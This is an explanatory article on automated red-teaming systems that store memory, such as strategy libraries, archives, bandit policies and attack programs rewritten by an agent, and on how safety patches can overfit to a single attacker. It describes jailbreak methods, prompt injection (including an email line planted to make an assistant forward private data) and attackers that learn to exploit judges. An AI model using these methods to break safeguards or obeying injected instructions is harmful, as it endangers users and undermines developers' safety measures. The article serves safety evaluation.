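# Red-teaming systems that accumulate memory, and the risk of overfitting defenses to them

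## What is a red-teaming system with memory, and what would it mean to overfit to one?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before a malicious attacker does. For AI, the US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities through testing, often by adversarial methods. Researchers who work on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often use the term to include fixing the faults. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes probing a model for harmful outputs "and then updating the model to avoid such outputs".

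For their own study, the team at the AI company Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and get it to say offensive or harmful things. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The workers produced 38,961 attacks, and the researchers used the workers' choices to train a scoring model, which helped them build safer versions of the assistant. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, so a model made safer with this data may have learned to resist those workers' habits and not much else.

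Since then, developers have automated much of the attacking, and some of the software they use keeps what it learns. The worry about the 50 crowdworkers now applies to a single program that may supply most of the attacks a model trains on.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the attack success rate

The *attacker* is the system or person that searches for inputs that make a model fail. The *target* is the model or system under attack.

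A jailbreak is an input that gets a target to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses weapon-building instructions as an example. A prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in one stream. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the attack to try to override the application developer's instructions. In an indirect one, the attack is in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or a file. For example, a line planted in an email might tell an AI assistant to forward private data to a stranger, and the assistant's user may never see that line.

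Red teamers score attacks by the attack success rate, or ASR. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a common formula. The attacker modifies each of N test requests, and the target replies to the modified versions. A judge, usually another language model, marks each reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. The ASR is the sum of the marks divided by N.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published success rates generally count goals reached, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If one try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 1% chance per try becomes about 98% over 392 tries. One paper allowed its own method 392 replies per request and a rival method one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%, respectively.

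The same arithmetic distorts how much a fix appears to help. Suppose a developer cuts an attack's chance of success per try from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold improvement. The chance of at least one success in 392 tries falls from 98% to about 32%, which looks like only a threefold improvement.

Judges also make mistakes, and their error rates differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their worked case, two targets both fail half the time and the judge correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. A repair that changes how a target words its replies could change the judge's error rates, and therefore the measured ASR, without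 changing the target's safety. A model can also appear safer because it refuses more requests or has become less capable, as OpenAI warns in *GPT‑Red* (2026), its announcement of an automated attacker of that name.

### The loop, with and without a memory

Developers run red teaming as a loop. The attacker tries to break the target, the developer records what worked and patches the target, and the attacker tries again. A *patch* is any change the developer makes to the target in response to successful attacks, from adding one filter rule to running a full round of training.

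Attackers differ in what they carry from one round to the next. PAIR, a method from 2023, uses one language model to rewrite a forbidden request repeatedly until the target complies, then starts the next request with nothing carried over. Other attackers have a *memory*, something that persists from one run to later ones. It may be a library of strategies written in words, a buffer of old attempts reused in later training, or a table of how often each kind of attack has worked. It may also be the weights of the attacker's neural network, the numbers that training adjusts.

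One reason to want a memory is that it can reduce the number of model calls an attack needs. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of theirs by switching it off. Their attacker looks up similar past cases and the success rates of past attacks before it picks a method. The memory starts out empty and fills as the attacker works, though a user can also load it with data from earlier sessions. Against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on a standard set of harmful requests called HarmBench, the attacker reached an ASR of 69% with 16 model calls per test case. Without the memory, it reached 43% and needed 24 calls. When it picked its methods at random, it reached 12%. These are large differences, but they come from one target and one benchmark, so their size may not carry over to others.

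The saving depends on whether old experience still works on new targets. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which introduces an attacker for prompt injection, observes that attackers trained by trial and error often transfer poorly between targets. A developer testing several models may therefore have to repeat the training for each one. The paper's own attacker instead stores its experience as written strategies, which transferred well to other targets.

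Developers also want harder attacks than a system tends to produce when it starts from scratch. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) describes a system that saves attack methods as reusable modules, then refines and combines them based on their results. This raised its average attack success rate by 17.5 percentage points on the AdvBench benchmark and 13.4 points on HarmBench. The gain against GPT-5.4 on AdvBench was 48.6 points. Several of the new methods also worked on targets that weren't used to develop them.

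Automated red teaming can also supply training data. OpenAI explains that exercises with human red teamers take a long time to design and run, and that they cannot produce attacks in the volume and variety that training needs. Existing collections of attacks are small. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *GPT-Red*, the technical paper behind the announcement, that models can "quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in these collections and stay vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. An attacker that keeps improving can produce new examples for as long as someone pays for the computing. But if the developer also uses that attacker to check the patched target, the training examples and the test attacks come from the same system.

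### Overfitting to the attacker

In machine learning, a model overfits when it learns the particulars of its training examples instead of the general rule behind them, so it does well on those examples and badly on new ones. Researchers guard against this by holding back some examples during training and testing the model on them.

Safety filters offer a real example of apparent overfitting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new prompts written for the study. Every filter did worse on the new prompts. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% on the public prompts to 24.1% on the new ones. Difficulty alone is unlikely to explain this drop, since another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, fell only 6.5 points on the same prompts. The paper suggests that the filters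 may have overfit to the public collections, possibly because their training data included some of those prompts.

A patch can overfit to an attacker in the same way that a model can overfit to its training examples. The *training attacker* is the one whose attacks the developer used to make the patch, and a *held-out attacker* is one whose attacks and methods the developer did not use. A patch overfits to the training attacker when it lowers that attacker's ASR much more than the ASR of held-out attackers of similar strength.

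Developers who train a model on known attacks assume that training on a diverse set of them should generalise to attacks the model has never seen. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes this assumption, then breaks defenses built on it with adaptive attacks, which are designed or optimised against a specific defense.

For example, suppose a developer has one target and two attackers, A and B. The developer trains the target on the attacks that A found, without involving B, and then lets both attack again.

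| Invented example | ASR before the patch | ASR after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker A (training attacker) | 60% | 3% |
| Attacker B (held-out attacker) | 50% | 45% |

A developer who looks only at the first row will report that the patch stopped 95% of successful attacks. That is true of A, but B lost only a tenth of its successes. If the rates come from 100 goals, B's five-point drop is small enough to be chance.

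If both attackers pursued the same 100 goals, the table also implies that on at least two of them the patch stopped A, but the target still does the forbidden thing when B attacks. Before the patch, A reached 60 goals and missed 40. B now reaches 45, so at least five of those must be goals that A used to reach. A now reaches only three goals in all, which leaves at least two that B reaches and A no longer does. If B's present successes are unrelated to A's old ones, the number is closer to 25.

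The attackers need to be of similar strength because if B had started at 5% and ended at 4.5%, nobody could have concluded much from the change.

### Why an attack success rate falls

Suppose the developer has no attacker B and sees only A's success rate drop from 60% to 3%. Apart from measurement error and a target that now refuses everything, the drop has three possible explanations.

The weakness may be gone, so that the target now recognises a class of harmful requests it used to comply with, however anyone phrases them. The developer hopes for this outcome, and if it has happened, B's rate should fall along with A's.

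The target may instead have learned to recognize A's usual attacks. If A nearly always wraps its requests in fiction, a target trained on thousands of them may refuse harmful requests inside stories but still comply when the same requests are disguised another way. A's success rate then falls sharply, while B's barely changes.

The remaining possibility is that the attacker, A, has stopped exploring. An attacker with a memory tends to reuse what has worked, but after the patch its stored successes are out of date. If A keeps producing variations of them, its success rate will fall even though a different approach within its abilities would still succeed. Wallace and colleagues saw a related effect in early experiments, where attackers that trained against a single model often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

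In the invented example, B's 45% rules out the hopeful explanation, at least as a full account. To distinguish between the other two, the developer could wipe A's memory and let it start over against the patched target. If A's success rate climbed back towards 60%, its memory had been keeping it on old attacks. If the rate stayed near 3%, the target has learned to resist the sort of attack that A produces. In practice, a mixture is probably common. The following sections are about how to tell these explanations apart.

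### The opposite error

An attacker can also overfit, because some of what it learns from attacking one model applies only to that model, and its memory retains this. Zhou and colleagues warn that their system may find narrow exploits that work on one model but do not generalise to others or to real-world use, and that people who read too much into its results could get a false sense of security.

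The two errors reinforce each other. Suppose an attacker finds a quirk in one target and fills its memory with variations on it, and the developer trains the target on those variations. The easiest thing for the target to learn is the pattern they share, so a narrow attacker makes a narrow patch more likely. A narrow patch then keeps the attacker narrow, because a small change of wording may be enough to get past it, and the attacker has no need to look for anything new. The next batch of training data then consists of the old attacks with small changes. Each patch fixes a real flaw and lowers A's ASR, but B, which nobody has run, would still succeed almost as often as it did at the start.

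## How do these systems store and reuse what they learn?

An attacker with a memory runs the same loop as any other attacker, with two extra jobs. It looks something up before each attempt and records something afterwards. In outline:

```
memory = empty, or loaded from an earlier run
for each goal:
    last_reply = none
    repeat up to T times:
        RETRIEVE  hints from memory, using the goal and last_reply
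        ATTACK    attacker writes a prompt from the goal and the hints
                  target replies
        SCORE     judge rates the reply
        WRITE     goal, hints, prompt, reply and score to a log
        UPDATE    memory from the log (skip this if learning is off)
        stop if the score is high enough
        last_reply = reply
```

The systems below differ mainly in what they keep at the update step, which affects what the attacker tries first after a developer patches the target.

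### Strategy libraries

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that writes its own library of jailbreak strategies. It first warms up on 50 harmful requests. The library starts empty, so the attacker model tries any strategy it can generate. A scoring model rates every reply, and the system logs each prompt with its reply and score.

The system then draws pairs of attempts from the log. If one scored higher, the system treats its prompt as having used a strategy the other lacked. Another language model compares the two prompts and writes a library entry with a name, a short definition and the better prompt as an example. This model is also given the names and definitions already in the library, so that it doesn't add the same strategy twice. Because the system attributes the whole rise in score to the prompt, a mistake by the scoring model can enter the library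 as a strategy.

The system files each entry under the reply that the worse prompt received. If a target later gives a similar reply, the strategy that improved on it before may work again. To compare replies, the system converts them to embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It finds the entries that best match the latest reply and keeps those with the largest rises in score. If the best strategy raised the score by more than 5 points, the attacker must use it. If the best rise was between 2 and 5, the attacker gets several strategies and may combine them. If it was below 2, the system tells the attacker to avoid those strategies and find a new one.

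After the warm-up, the attacker kept learning as it went through the 400 requests in HarmBench five times. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and ran the requests once more. The average ASR across eight models was 57.7%, against 33.1% for the next best method. Practising on the same requests would normally make the result suspect, but the rival methods got the same number of iterations, and the attacker's success fell by less than 4% on requests from other datasets.

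With the library built, a successful jailbreak took 6.7 queries on average, compared with about 52 for PAIR. But Zhou and colleagues estimate that building it takes about 60,000 queries. If the two papers count queries in roughly the same way, the library saves queries overall only after some 1,300 successful jailbreaks.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a library built with one model works against others. They built a library of 21 strategies using Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, then used it against seven targets. With the library frozen and Llama-2-7B still attacking, the ASR ranged from 27.5% on Llama-2-7B itself to 48.0% on Google's Gemini Pro. They interpret this as strong transfer, but they didn't run the attack with an empty library, so some targets may have been easier to break.

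When learning was switched back on in the same experiment, the library stayed at 21 strategies on every target with Llama-2-7B attacking, and the ASR barely moved. With other attacking models, the library grew to as many as 35 strategies and the ASR rose by up to 4.9 points. Changing only the target added no strategies, apparently because Llama-2-7B could not generate any more new ones. A developer who patches a target and reruns the same attacker could run into the same limit and mistake it for evidence that the patch is robust.

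Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar (2026), in *PLAGUE*, doubt that the library contributes much to AutoDAN-Turbo's results. They saw very little retrieval when it ran, and only human-written strategies added at the start seemed to them to make a clear difference. Their own multi-turn attacker searches by similarity of goals instead of replies, retrieving up to two past plans and filling any gap with a random one. It reached an ASR of 81.4% on OpenAI's o3 and 67.3% on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

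If a patched target refuses in new words, a lookup by reply may return poor matches, while a lookup by goal should return the same strategies as before, including those the patch stopped.

### Success rates, and new attacks from the literature

AutoRedTeamer, the attacker built by Zhou and colleagues, picks from a toolbox of ready-made attacks, so much of its memory is statistics. One part stores earlier test cases with the attacks chosen for them. Another records how often each attack has succeeded, how many queries it needs and how many times the system has used it. The system also tracks which combinations of attacks have worked. A short-term part lists what it has already tried on the current case. A language model reads all this, chooses the next attack and gives a written reason.

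In the GPT-4o test described earlier, the full system's ASR was 57 points higher than that of random selection, and memory accounts for 26 of those points. The other 31 come from the judgment of the language model that makes the selections. That model has some knowledge of jailbreaks before it receives any results, and wiping the attacker's memory does not remove it.

A second agent keeps adding to the toolbox. It searches an academic database for recent papers on jailbreaking, scores them for novelty and reported results, and writes code for the promising attacks. It also combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. It tests each attack it adds on part of HarmBench and reworks any that succeed less than 30% of the time. The toolbox started with four human-designed attacks, and the agent added eight. On Llama-3.1-70B, the full toolbox reached an attack success rate of 82%, compared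 with 75% for the human-designed attacks alone and 78% for the agent's alone.

This makes it harder to find a held-out attacker. PAIR is one of the four attacks in AutoRedTeamer's starting toolbox, so a developer who patches a model against AutoRedTeamer and then tests it with PAIR is partly testing on the training data. The same could be true of any published attack that the second agent has found.

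Running success rates can mislead because the system chooses where to use each attack, and an attack it saves for easy cases will look better than it is. Zhou and colleagues therefore took the ten best combinations from memory and tested each separately on HarmBench. The best one, which paired an expert's jailbreak prompt with a method that disguises words as pictures made of text, reached an 83% success rate on Llama-3.1-70B. The whole system achieved about the same rate, so most of the memory's value on this target came from a single entry.

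Old statistics can also mislead after a patch. Suppose an attack succeeded 80 times in 100 before the patch and never succeeds again. If the system keeps a plain average, the attack's recorded success rate will still be 40% after 100 more attempts.

### Archives that keep the best attack of each type

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) stores the attacks themselves in an archive, a grid with ten risk categories, such as fraud, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The design comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that looks for many good solutions of different types instead of a single best one.

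At each step, the system draws a stored prompt at random and picks a different cell to improve, favouring cells with weak prompts. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell's risk category, then rewrites it again to fit the attack style. If the result is too similar to the original, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system sends the new prompt to the target, and a judge compares the reply with the reply to the cell's current prompt. The cell keeps only the prompt that drew the more harmful reply.

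The system can thus adapt a successful prompt about one crime into a prompt about another. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch did worse. In a side experiment on trivia questions that a model gets wrong, reusing earlier questions filled 97% of the grid, compared with 90% when writing from scratch.

After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the prompts in the archive worked on Llama 2 7B and on Llama 3 8B. The system was free to choose these prompts, which is a much easier test than meeting fixed goals. When aimed at 100 specific harmful behaviours, the method succeeded on 41 according to one classifier and 7 according to another.

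*RainbowPlus* (2025) argues that keeping one prompt per cell limits the archive's variety. A related problem is that the grid does not record how its prompts came about. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) addresses this by adding a short history to each cell, containing the last three prompts that won the cell and a written critique of how well each one worked. The rewriting model receives this history when it adapts a new prompt to the cell's attack style. The attack success rate on Llama 2 7B rose from 54% to 74%.

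More than half of that gain came from two of the eleven risk categories. Success on specialised advice rose from 0% to 70%, and on privacy from 30% to 90%. The experiment added the history and the critiques together, so we can't tell which helped. Lengthening the history did not consistently help. After 1,000 steps, the attack success rate was 62% with two past prompts per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. Toh and colleagues could not reproduce the original Rainbow Teaming results, mainly, they believe, because their rewriting model was a tenth of the size.

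### A learned policy for choosing attacks

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, start with human material: 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet. The system combines one request with one tactic to make each instruction for the attacker model. This gives about 670 million possible instructions, too many to try, so the system learns which kinds are worth trying.

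The learner is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, sees the reward for that option only, and uses features of the options to guess how good the others would be. Here it is a neural network with just 2,201 weights. On each trial, the system puts together 500 random instructions and converts each to a short embedding, x. For each one it draws a predicted reward from a normal distribution with

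mean μ = f(x) and variance σ² = λ gᵀU⁻¹g.

In these formulas, f(x) is the network's output and g is its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. The matrix U summarizes past choices, and the system adds ggᵀ to it after each trial. Instructions that resemble many earlier choices therefore get a small variance, and unfamiliar ones get a large one. The system chooses the instruction with the highest draw, so it can choose an unfamiliar one by chance. The setting λ controls how often that happens.

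The attacker model then writes a prompt from the winning instruction, the target replies, and a judge's verdict updates the network. If the attack succeeded, the system blocks that exact instruction from reuse. The bandit carries forward an estimate of which regions of the space are promising.

Zymet and colleagues also tested whether a bandit trained on one target works on another without further training. The table gives the ASR for the bandit they set to exploit its successes aggressively.

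| Target | Random instructions | Bandit trained on this target | Bandit trained on the other target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 56.7% | 55.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 45.0% | 25.4% |

On Mistral-7B, a bandit trained on the harder target, Llama-3-70B, did almost as well as one trained on Mistral-7B itself. A bandit trained on Mistral-7B lost nearly half of its success rate on Llama-3-70B, though it still did almost three times as well as random choice. The comparison slightly favors the transferred bandits because the middle column includes early trials in which the bandit was still learning. This may be why a more exploratory bandit did better on Llama-3-70B after training on Mistral-7B (18.4%) than one that learned on Llama-3-70B from the start (15.5%).

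### Attack programs that an agent rewrites

In all the systems described so far, people wrote the code that turns memory into attacks, and it doesn't change. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets a coding agent rewrite this code. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, edits a single file that contains the whole attack method: the templates, how often to use each technique, and which targets to send the results to. A separate program that the agent can't edit runs the file for five minutes and scores it. Success rate makes up 60% of the score, and variety, novelty, coverage of harm categories and coverage of targets make up 10% each.

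The system keeps the new version if the score goes up and restores the old one if it doesn't. Either way, the agent writes its hypothesis, the change it made and the result in a notebook that it consults in later rounds. The program therefore contains only the changes that helped, while the notebook also covers the ones that failed.

Gautam and colleagues tested how much the freedom to rewrite code helped by running three versions for 30 rounds each against GPT-4.1. The first could only change numerical settings, such as how often to use each technique. The second could also add new strategies written in words, much as AutoDAN-Turbo does. The third could change anything in the file. Over the last 13 rounds, their average success rates were 46%, 64% and 79%. In the second version, each new strategy made the attacks more novel for only a round or two before the attacks began to look alike again.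 The experiment used a single target, so the gaps may be larger or smaller on others.

The main result comes from a longer run against four models. The researchers selected 200 successful prompts from that run and tested them on five models not used in the search. The prompts had an average attack success rate of 40.0%, which is 17.0 points higher than the best of eight existing collections. Most of that lead comes from GPT-4.1-mini, where the new prompts scored 88% and the best rival collection scored 37%. GPT-4.1-mini is a close relative of GPT-4.1, one of the four models used in the search. Excluding GPT-4.1-mini reduces the lead to 8.5 points. On GPT-5.2, the new prompts worked 3% of the time.

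A second run targeted two OpenAI models with stronger safety training, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. On Grok 4 and Kimi-K2.5, which come from other developers, its prompts did better than those from the first run, but their success rate on GPT-5.2 was only 8.5%. When Gautam and colleagues sent the second run's prompts to its two target models again, only about 29% of those that had broken GPT-5.4 worked a second time, as did about 43% of those that had broken o4-mini. Models choose their words partly at random, so a memory that saves every prompt that has worked once will collect many that worked by chance.

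*AgenticRed* (2026) takes a similar approach but keeps an archive of complete red-teaming systems. In each generation, a language model writes several new systems, and only the best performers enter the archive. Later generations also inherit a collection of past prompts, both successful and failed.

### Memory in trained weights

An attacker can also store experience in the weights of the language model that writes the attacks. The attacker writes a prompt, a judge scores the target's reply, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that prompts like the successful ones become more likely. The experience affects every word the model writes, so there is no separate lookup. OpenAI's GPT-Red learns this way. Some trained attackers also keep old attempts. Meta-Attacker, for example, has one buffer for successes and another for failures.

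Zymet and colleagues' bandit also stores its experience in weights, but it only chooses among instructions built from parts that people supplied. The attacker model that follows those instructions never changes. When the attacker itself is trained, it can learn to write prompts that nobody put in a library, and there is no list of what it has learned.

### What each kind forgets, and what carries over

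| Kind of memory | What it loses | Can a person read it? | How to wipe it | How well it moves to a new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy library | Attempts that did not raise the score | Yes, in plain words | Delete any entry | Works unchanged, though the gain over an empty library is unknown |
| Success statistics | When each success happened, if it keeps plain averages | Yes, as figures | Reset any figure | Users can load old data; Zhou and colleagues don't isolate the effect |
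| Archive by type | Every prompt that loses its cell | Yes, as full prompts | Empty any cell | 1% to 93% of prompts work, depending on the two models |
| Selection policy | The details of each attempt | Only through its choices | Reset the network | Keeps 56% to 98% of its success rate in the aggressive setting |
| Attack program | Changes that did not raise the score, unless the notes cover them | Yes, as code and notes | Restore an earlier version | 3% to 88% on models outside the search |
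| Trained weights | Skills that later training overwrites | No | Restore an earlier copy | Often poorly |

A readable memory lets a developer check what a patch will be trained on. If 40 entries in a strategy library are all variations on role play, anyone who opens the file can see it. If the system stores what it learns in a network, the developer has to infer this from the network's behaviour. Zymet and colleagues did so by grouping their more exploratory bandit's successful attacks by meaning, which gave 14 clusters of requests and nine families of tactics.

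With any of the first four kinds of memory, the developer can wipe it, as in the test suggested earlier, without changing the attacker model. If the attacker's weights were trained, the developer has to go back to a copy saved before training, which removes everything the attacker learned in training, including useful general skills. The weights have no separate entries that the developer could delete one at a time to see what difference each made.

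Memory seems to transfer better from hard targets to easy ones than the reverse. This held for both the bandit and the archives of Samvelyan and colleagues. Prompts collected against Llama 2 7B worked 64% of the time on Mistral 7B, which is easier to break, but prompts collected against Mistral 7B worked 1% of the time on Llama 2 7B. This may be partly because models have different weak points. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* reports distinct weakness profiles for GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

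A successful patch makes a target harder to attack, so an attacker that keeps its old memory is carrying it from an easier target to a harder one, which is the less favourable direction. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 prompts from their archives, then tested it on 300 more from archives they had held back. The share of those 300 prompts that worked fell from 92% before the training to 0.3% after it. When they ran the whole search again on the patched model, 39% of the prompts in the new archive worked. The patch had made the model much harder to attack, but the test on stored prompts had missed most of the remaining weakness.

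## Does experience make an attacker narrower?

A falling success rate is weak evidence of a stronger defense if the attacker has stopped exploring. Attackers trained only to succeed usually become narrower, and some end up writing practically a single prompt. Researchers call this mode collapse, a term from earlier work on generative adversarial networks. It means that a generator produces only a few kinds of output although many would succeed. But experience can also make attacks more varied if the designers build in an incentive for variety.

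### Why rewarding success favours a few attacks

Many attackers that store experience in their weights learn by reinforcement learning, in which the judge's score for a prompt serves as its reward, r. To keep the prompts readable, designers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the attacker as it was before training. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref).

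Here p(x) is the probability that the trained attacker writes prompt x, and p_ref(x) is the same probability for the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from p_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best solution. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one prompt to another gains nothing, so r(x) − β log(p(x)/p_ref(x)) must be the same for every prompt. Rearranging gives

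p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to use two strategies, which earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8. The trained attacker favors the better strategy by odds of exp(0.1/β) to 1. It uses that strategy about 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.01.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output the reference model might produce keeps some probability. This is true but doesn't help much in practice. At odds of 22,000 to 1 against the weaker strategy, a developer who collects 1,000 attacks has about a 4% chance of seeing it even once, although it works almost as well as the stronger one.

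Many systems give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The formula then keeps all successful prompts in their original proportions, so the attacker shouldn't narrow among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why it may narrow anyway. A real network often can't match the ideal distribution, so training must choose among imperfect ones, and when β is small, a slightly higher success rate outweighs a large loss of variety. Suppose a broad attacker succeeds 95% of the time with a divergence of 2, and a narrow one succeeds 99% of the time with a divergence of 5. With β at 0.1, the broad attacker scores 0.75 and the narrow one 0.49. With β at 0.01, the narrow attacker scores slightly higher, at 0.94 against 0.93.

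Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the learning process itself favours outcomes that are already common. In their simplified model, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes, i and j, changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j, where p is an outcome's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Suppose an attacker uses strategy A in 40% of its attempts and strategy B in 20%, and both always work, while the other 40% of attempts fail. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.6, so a is 0.4 for both strategies. A's term is 0.16 and B's is 0.08, so A's lead grows even though B works just as well. The gap grows more slowly as failures become rare, but it never closes. Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty counteracts this drift without removing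 its cause.

### Why reusing past successes can favour one by luck

An attacker whose weights never change can also become narrower. Suppose its library holds two equally good strategies, each starting with one credited success. The attacker retrieves each strategy with probability proportional to that strategy's success count, which failures leave unchanged.

This is a Pólya urn. In the standard version, which *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) describes, someone draws a ball from an urn of red and black balls and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k. In the long run, a strategy's share of the successes is therefore equally likely to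 fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and one run in five ends with a split more extreme than 90/10.

Early successes cause most of the narrowing. If both strategies start with ten credited successes instead of one, the chance of ending with a split more uneven than 90/10 falls below 1 in 100,000. A developer can therefore reduce this kind of narrowing by filling the library evenly before the attacker starts. Favouring past winners more than proportionally, for example by always retrieving the top entry, makes the narrowing worse. *The three faces of entropy for complex systems* (2017) places the Pólya urn on the boundary between ordinary random drawing and winner-takes-all processes. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) covers many other variants.

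Repeating the run from scratch helps to tell the two mechanisms apart. If the favourite strategy emerged by luck, different runs will have different favourites, and a developer can recover some variety by pooling attacks from several runs. If one strategy earns a higher reward, every run is likely to settle on it, and pooling won't help much.

### An attacker with one prompt

*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case of collapse. The paper compares six ways of generating attacks, all with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as the attacker. Two use no feedback from the target. One gives the attacker five example prompts, and the other trains it to imitate 3,003 harmful prompts from existing collections.

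Two methods used reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a basic algorithm, rewarded success and applied a KL penalty. PPO + Novelty used a more complex algorithm and added rewards for unpredictable text and for prompts unlike earlier ones.

The remaining two used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues defined the reward as

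R(x) = exp(average log harm score/β) × p_ref(x)^(1/γ).

The harm score is the judge's estimate of the probability that the target's reply is harmful. The second factor favours natural-sounding prompts. With γ at 1, the value Lee and colleagues used, the product of the two factors has the same form as the solution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, so a GFlowNet's results still depend on the choice of β. When they varied β, the GFlowNet's attacks became either much less varied or much less successful.

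The full method adds a second stage to reduce this problem. During the first stage, the GFlowNet trains partly on old prompts from a replay buffer, and the system saves every prompt that passes thresholds for harm and naturalness. The second stage starts from the attacker as it was before GFlowNet training and trains it to imitate the saved prompts, weighting them all equally regardless of score. Against Llama-2-7B, the first stage took 42 hours and the second took about two.

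Lee and colleagues trained attackers against Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, and tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on that model and ten others. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a harmful reply, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Gemma-2b-it | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Five example prompts | 18.31% | 7.71% to 27.31% |
| Imitation of existing prompts | 3.94% | 0.16% to 6.26% |
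| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 90.81% on Mistral-7B, 0% on the other nine |
| PPO + Novelty | 0% | 0% on all ten |
| GFlowNet | 11.57% | 4.48% to 43.64% |
| GFlowNet with second stage | 85.16% | 22.94% to 77.16% |

REINFORCE wrote almost the same prompt every time, so its row shows how a few nearly identical prompts performed. Those prompts never worked on nine models, including Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a later version of the model REINFORCE had trained on. A developer who relied on this attacker would have seen its success rate drop from 98% to zero between the two versions. The two-stage attacker's rate fell only from 85% to 77%.

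PPO + Novelty failed in the opposite way. Against Gemma-2b-it and Llama-2-7B, it never produced a prompt with a harm score above 0.2. When no prompts succeed, a novelty bonus mostly rewards failed prompts for being different from earlier ones.

Attackers can also converge on prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. When Lee and colleagues replaced their judge with a hate-speech classifier, the trained attackers learned to write prompts that drew refusals the classifier scored as successful attacks. The classifier gave one such refusal a harm score of 0.96, while the original judge gave it 0.02.

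In their last experiment, Lee and colleagues made six patched versions of Gemma-2b-it. They trained each version to refuse 1,024 prompts from a different attack method, then tested it on prompts from all six methods. The version patched against the two-stage attacker resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best. The other five versions remained vulnerable to the two-stage attacker.

This supports the idea that a narrow attacker produces a narrow patch, but the comparison is uneven. Resisting REINFORCE means resisting practically one prompt, and PPO + Novelty had found nothing that worked even before the patches. The failure of the other patches is better evidence, but the two-stage attacker was also much stronger than the others across models, so overfitting doesn't fully explain its success against those patches. The experiment also reused each method's prompts instead of retraining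 the attackers on the patched models.

### How variety changes over a long run

Lee and colleagues compared finished attackers, while Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how varied an attacker's attacks were throughout training. In each of three runs, Tava alternated between training an attacker and training a defender. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the defender learned to refuse attacks that had worked. After each of 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that it had not trained on. Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of attacks for the same request, then divided it by the untrained attacker's average, so 1 means no change.

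In two of the three runs, variety rose at first, to 1.41 after one update in one run and 1.66 after two updates in the other. By the final check, it had fallen to between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three. Over the same period, the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%.

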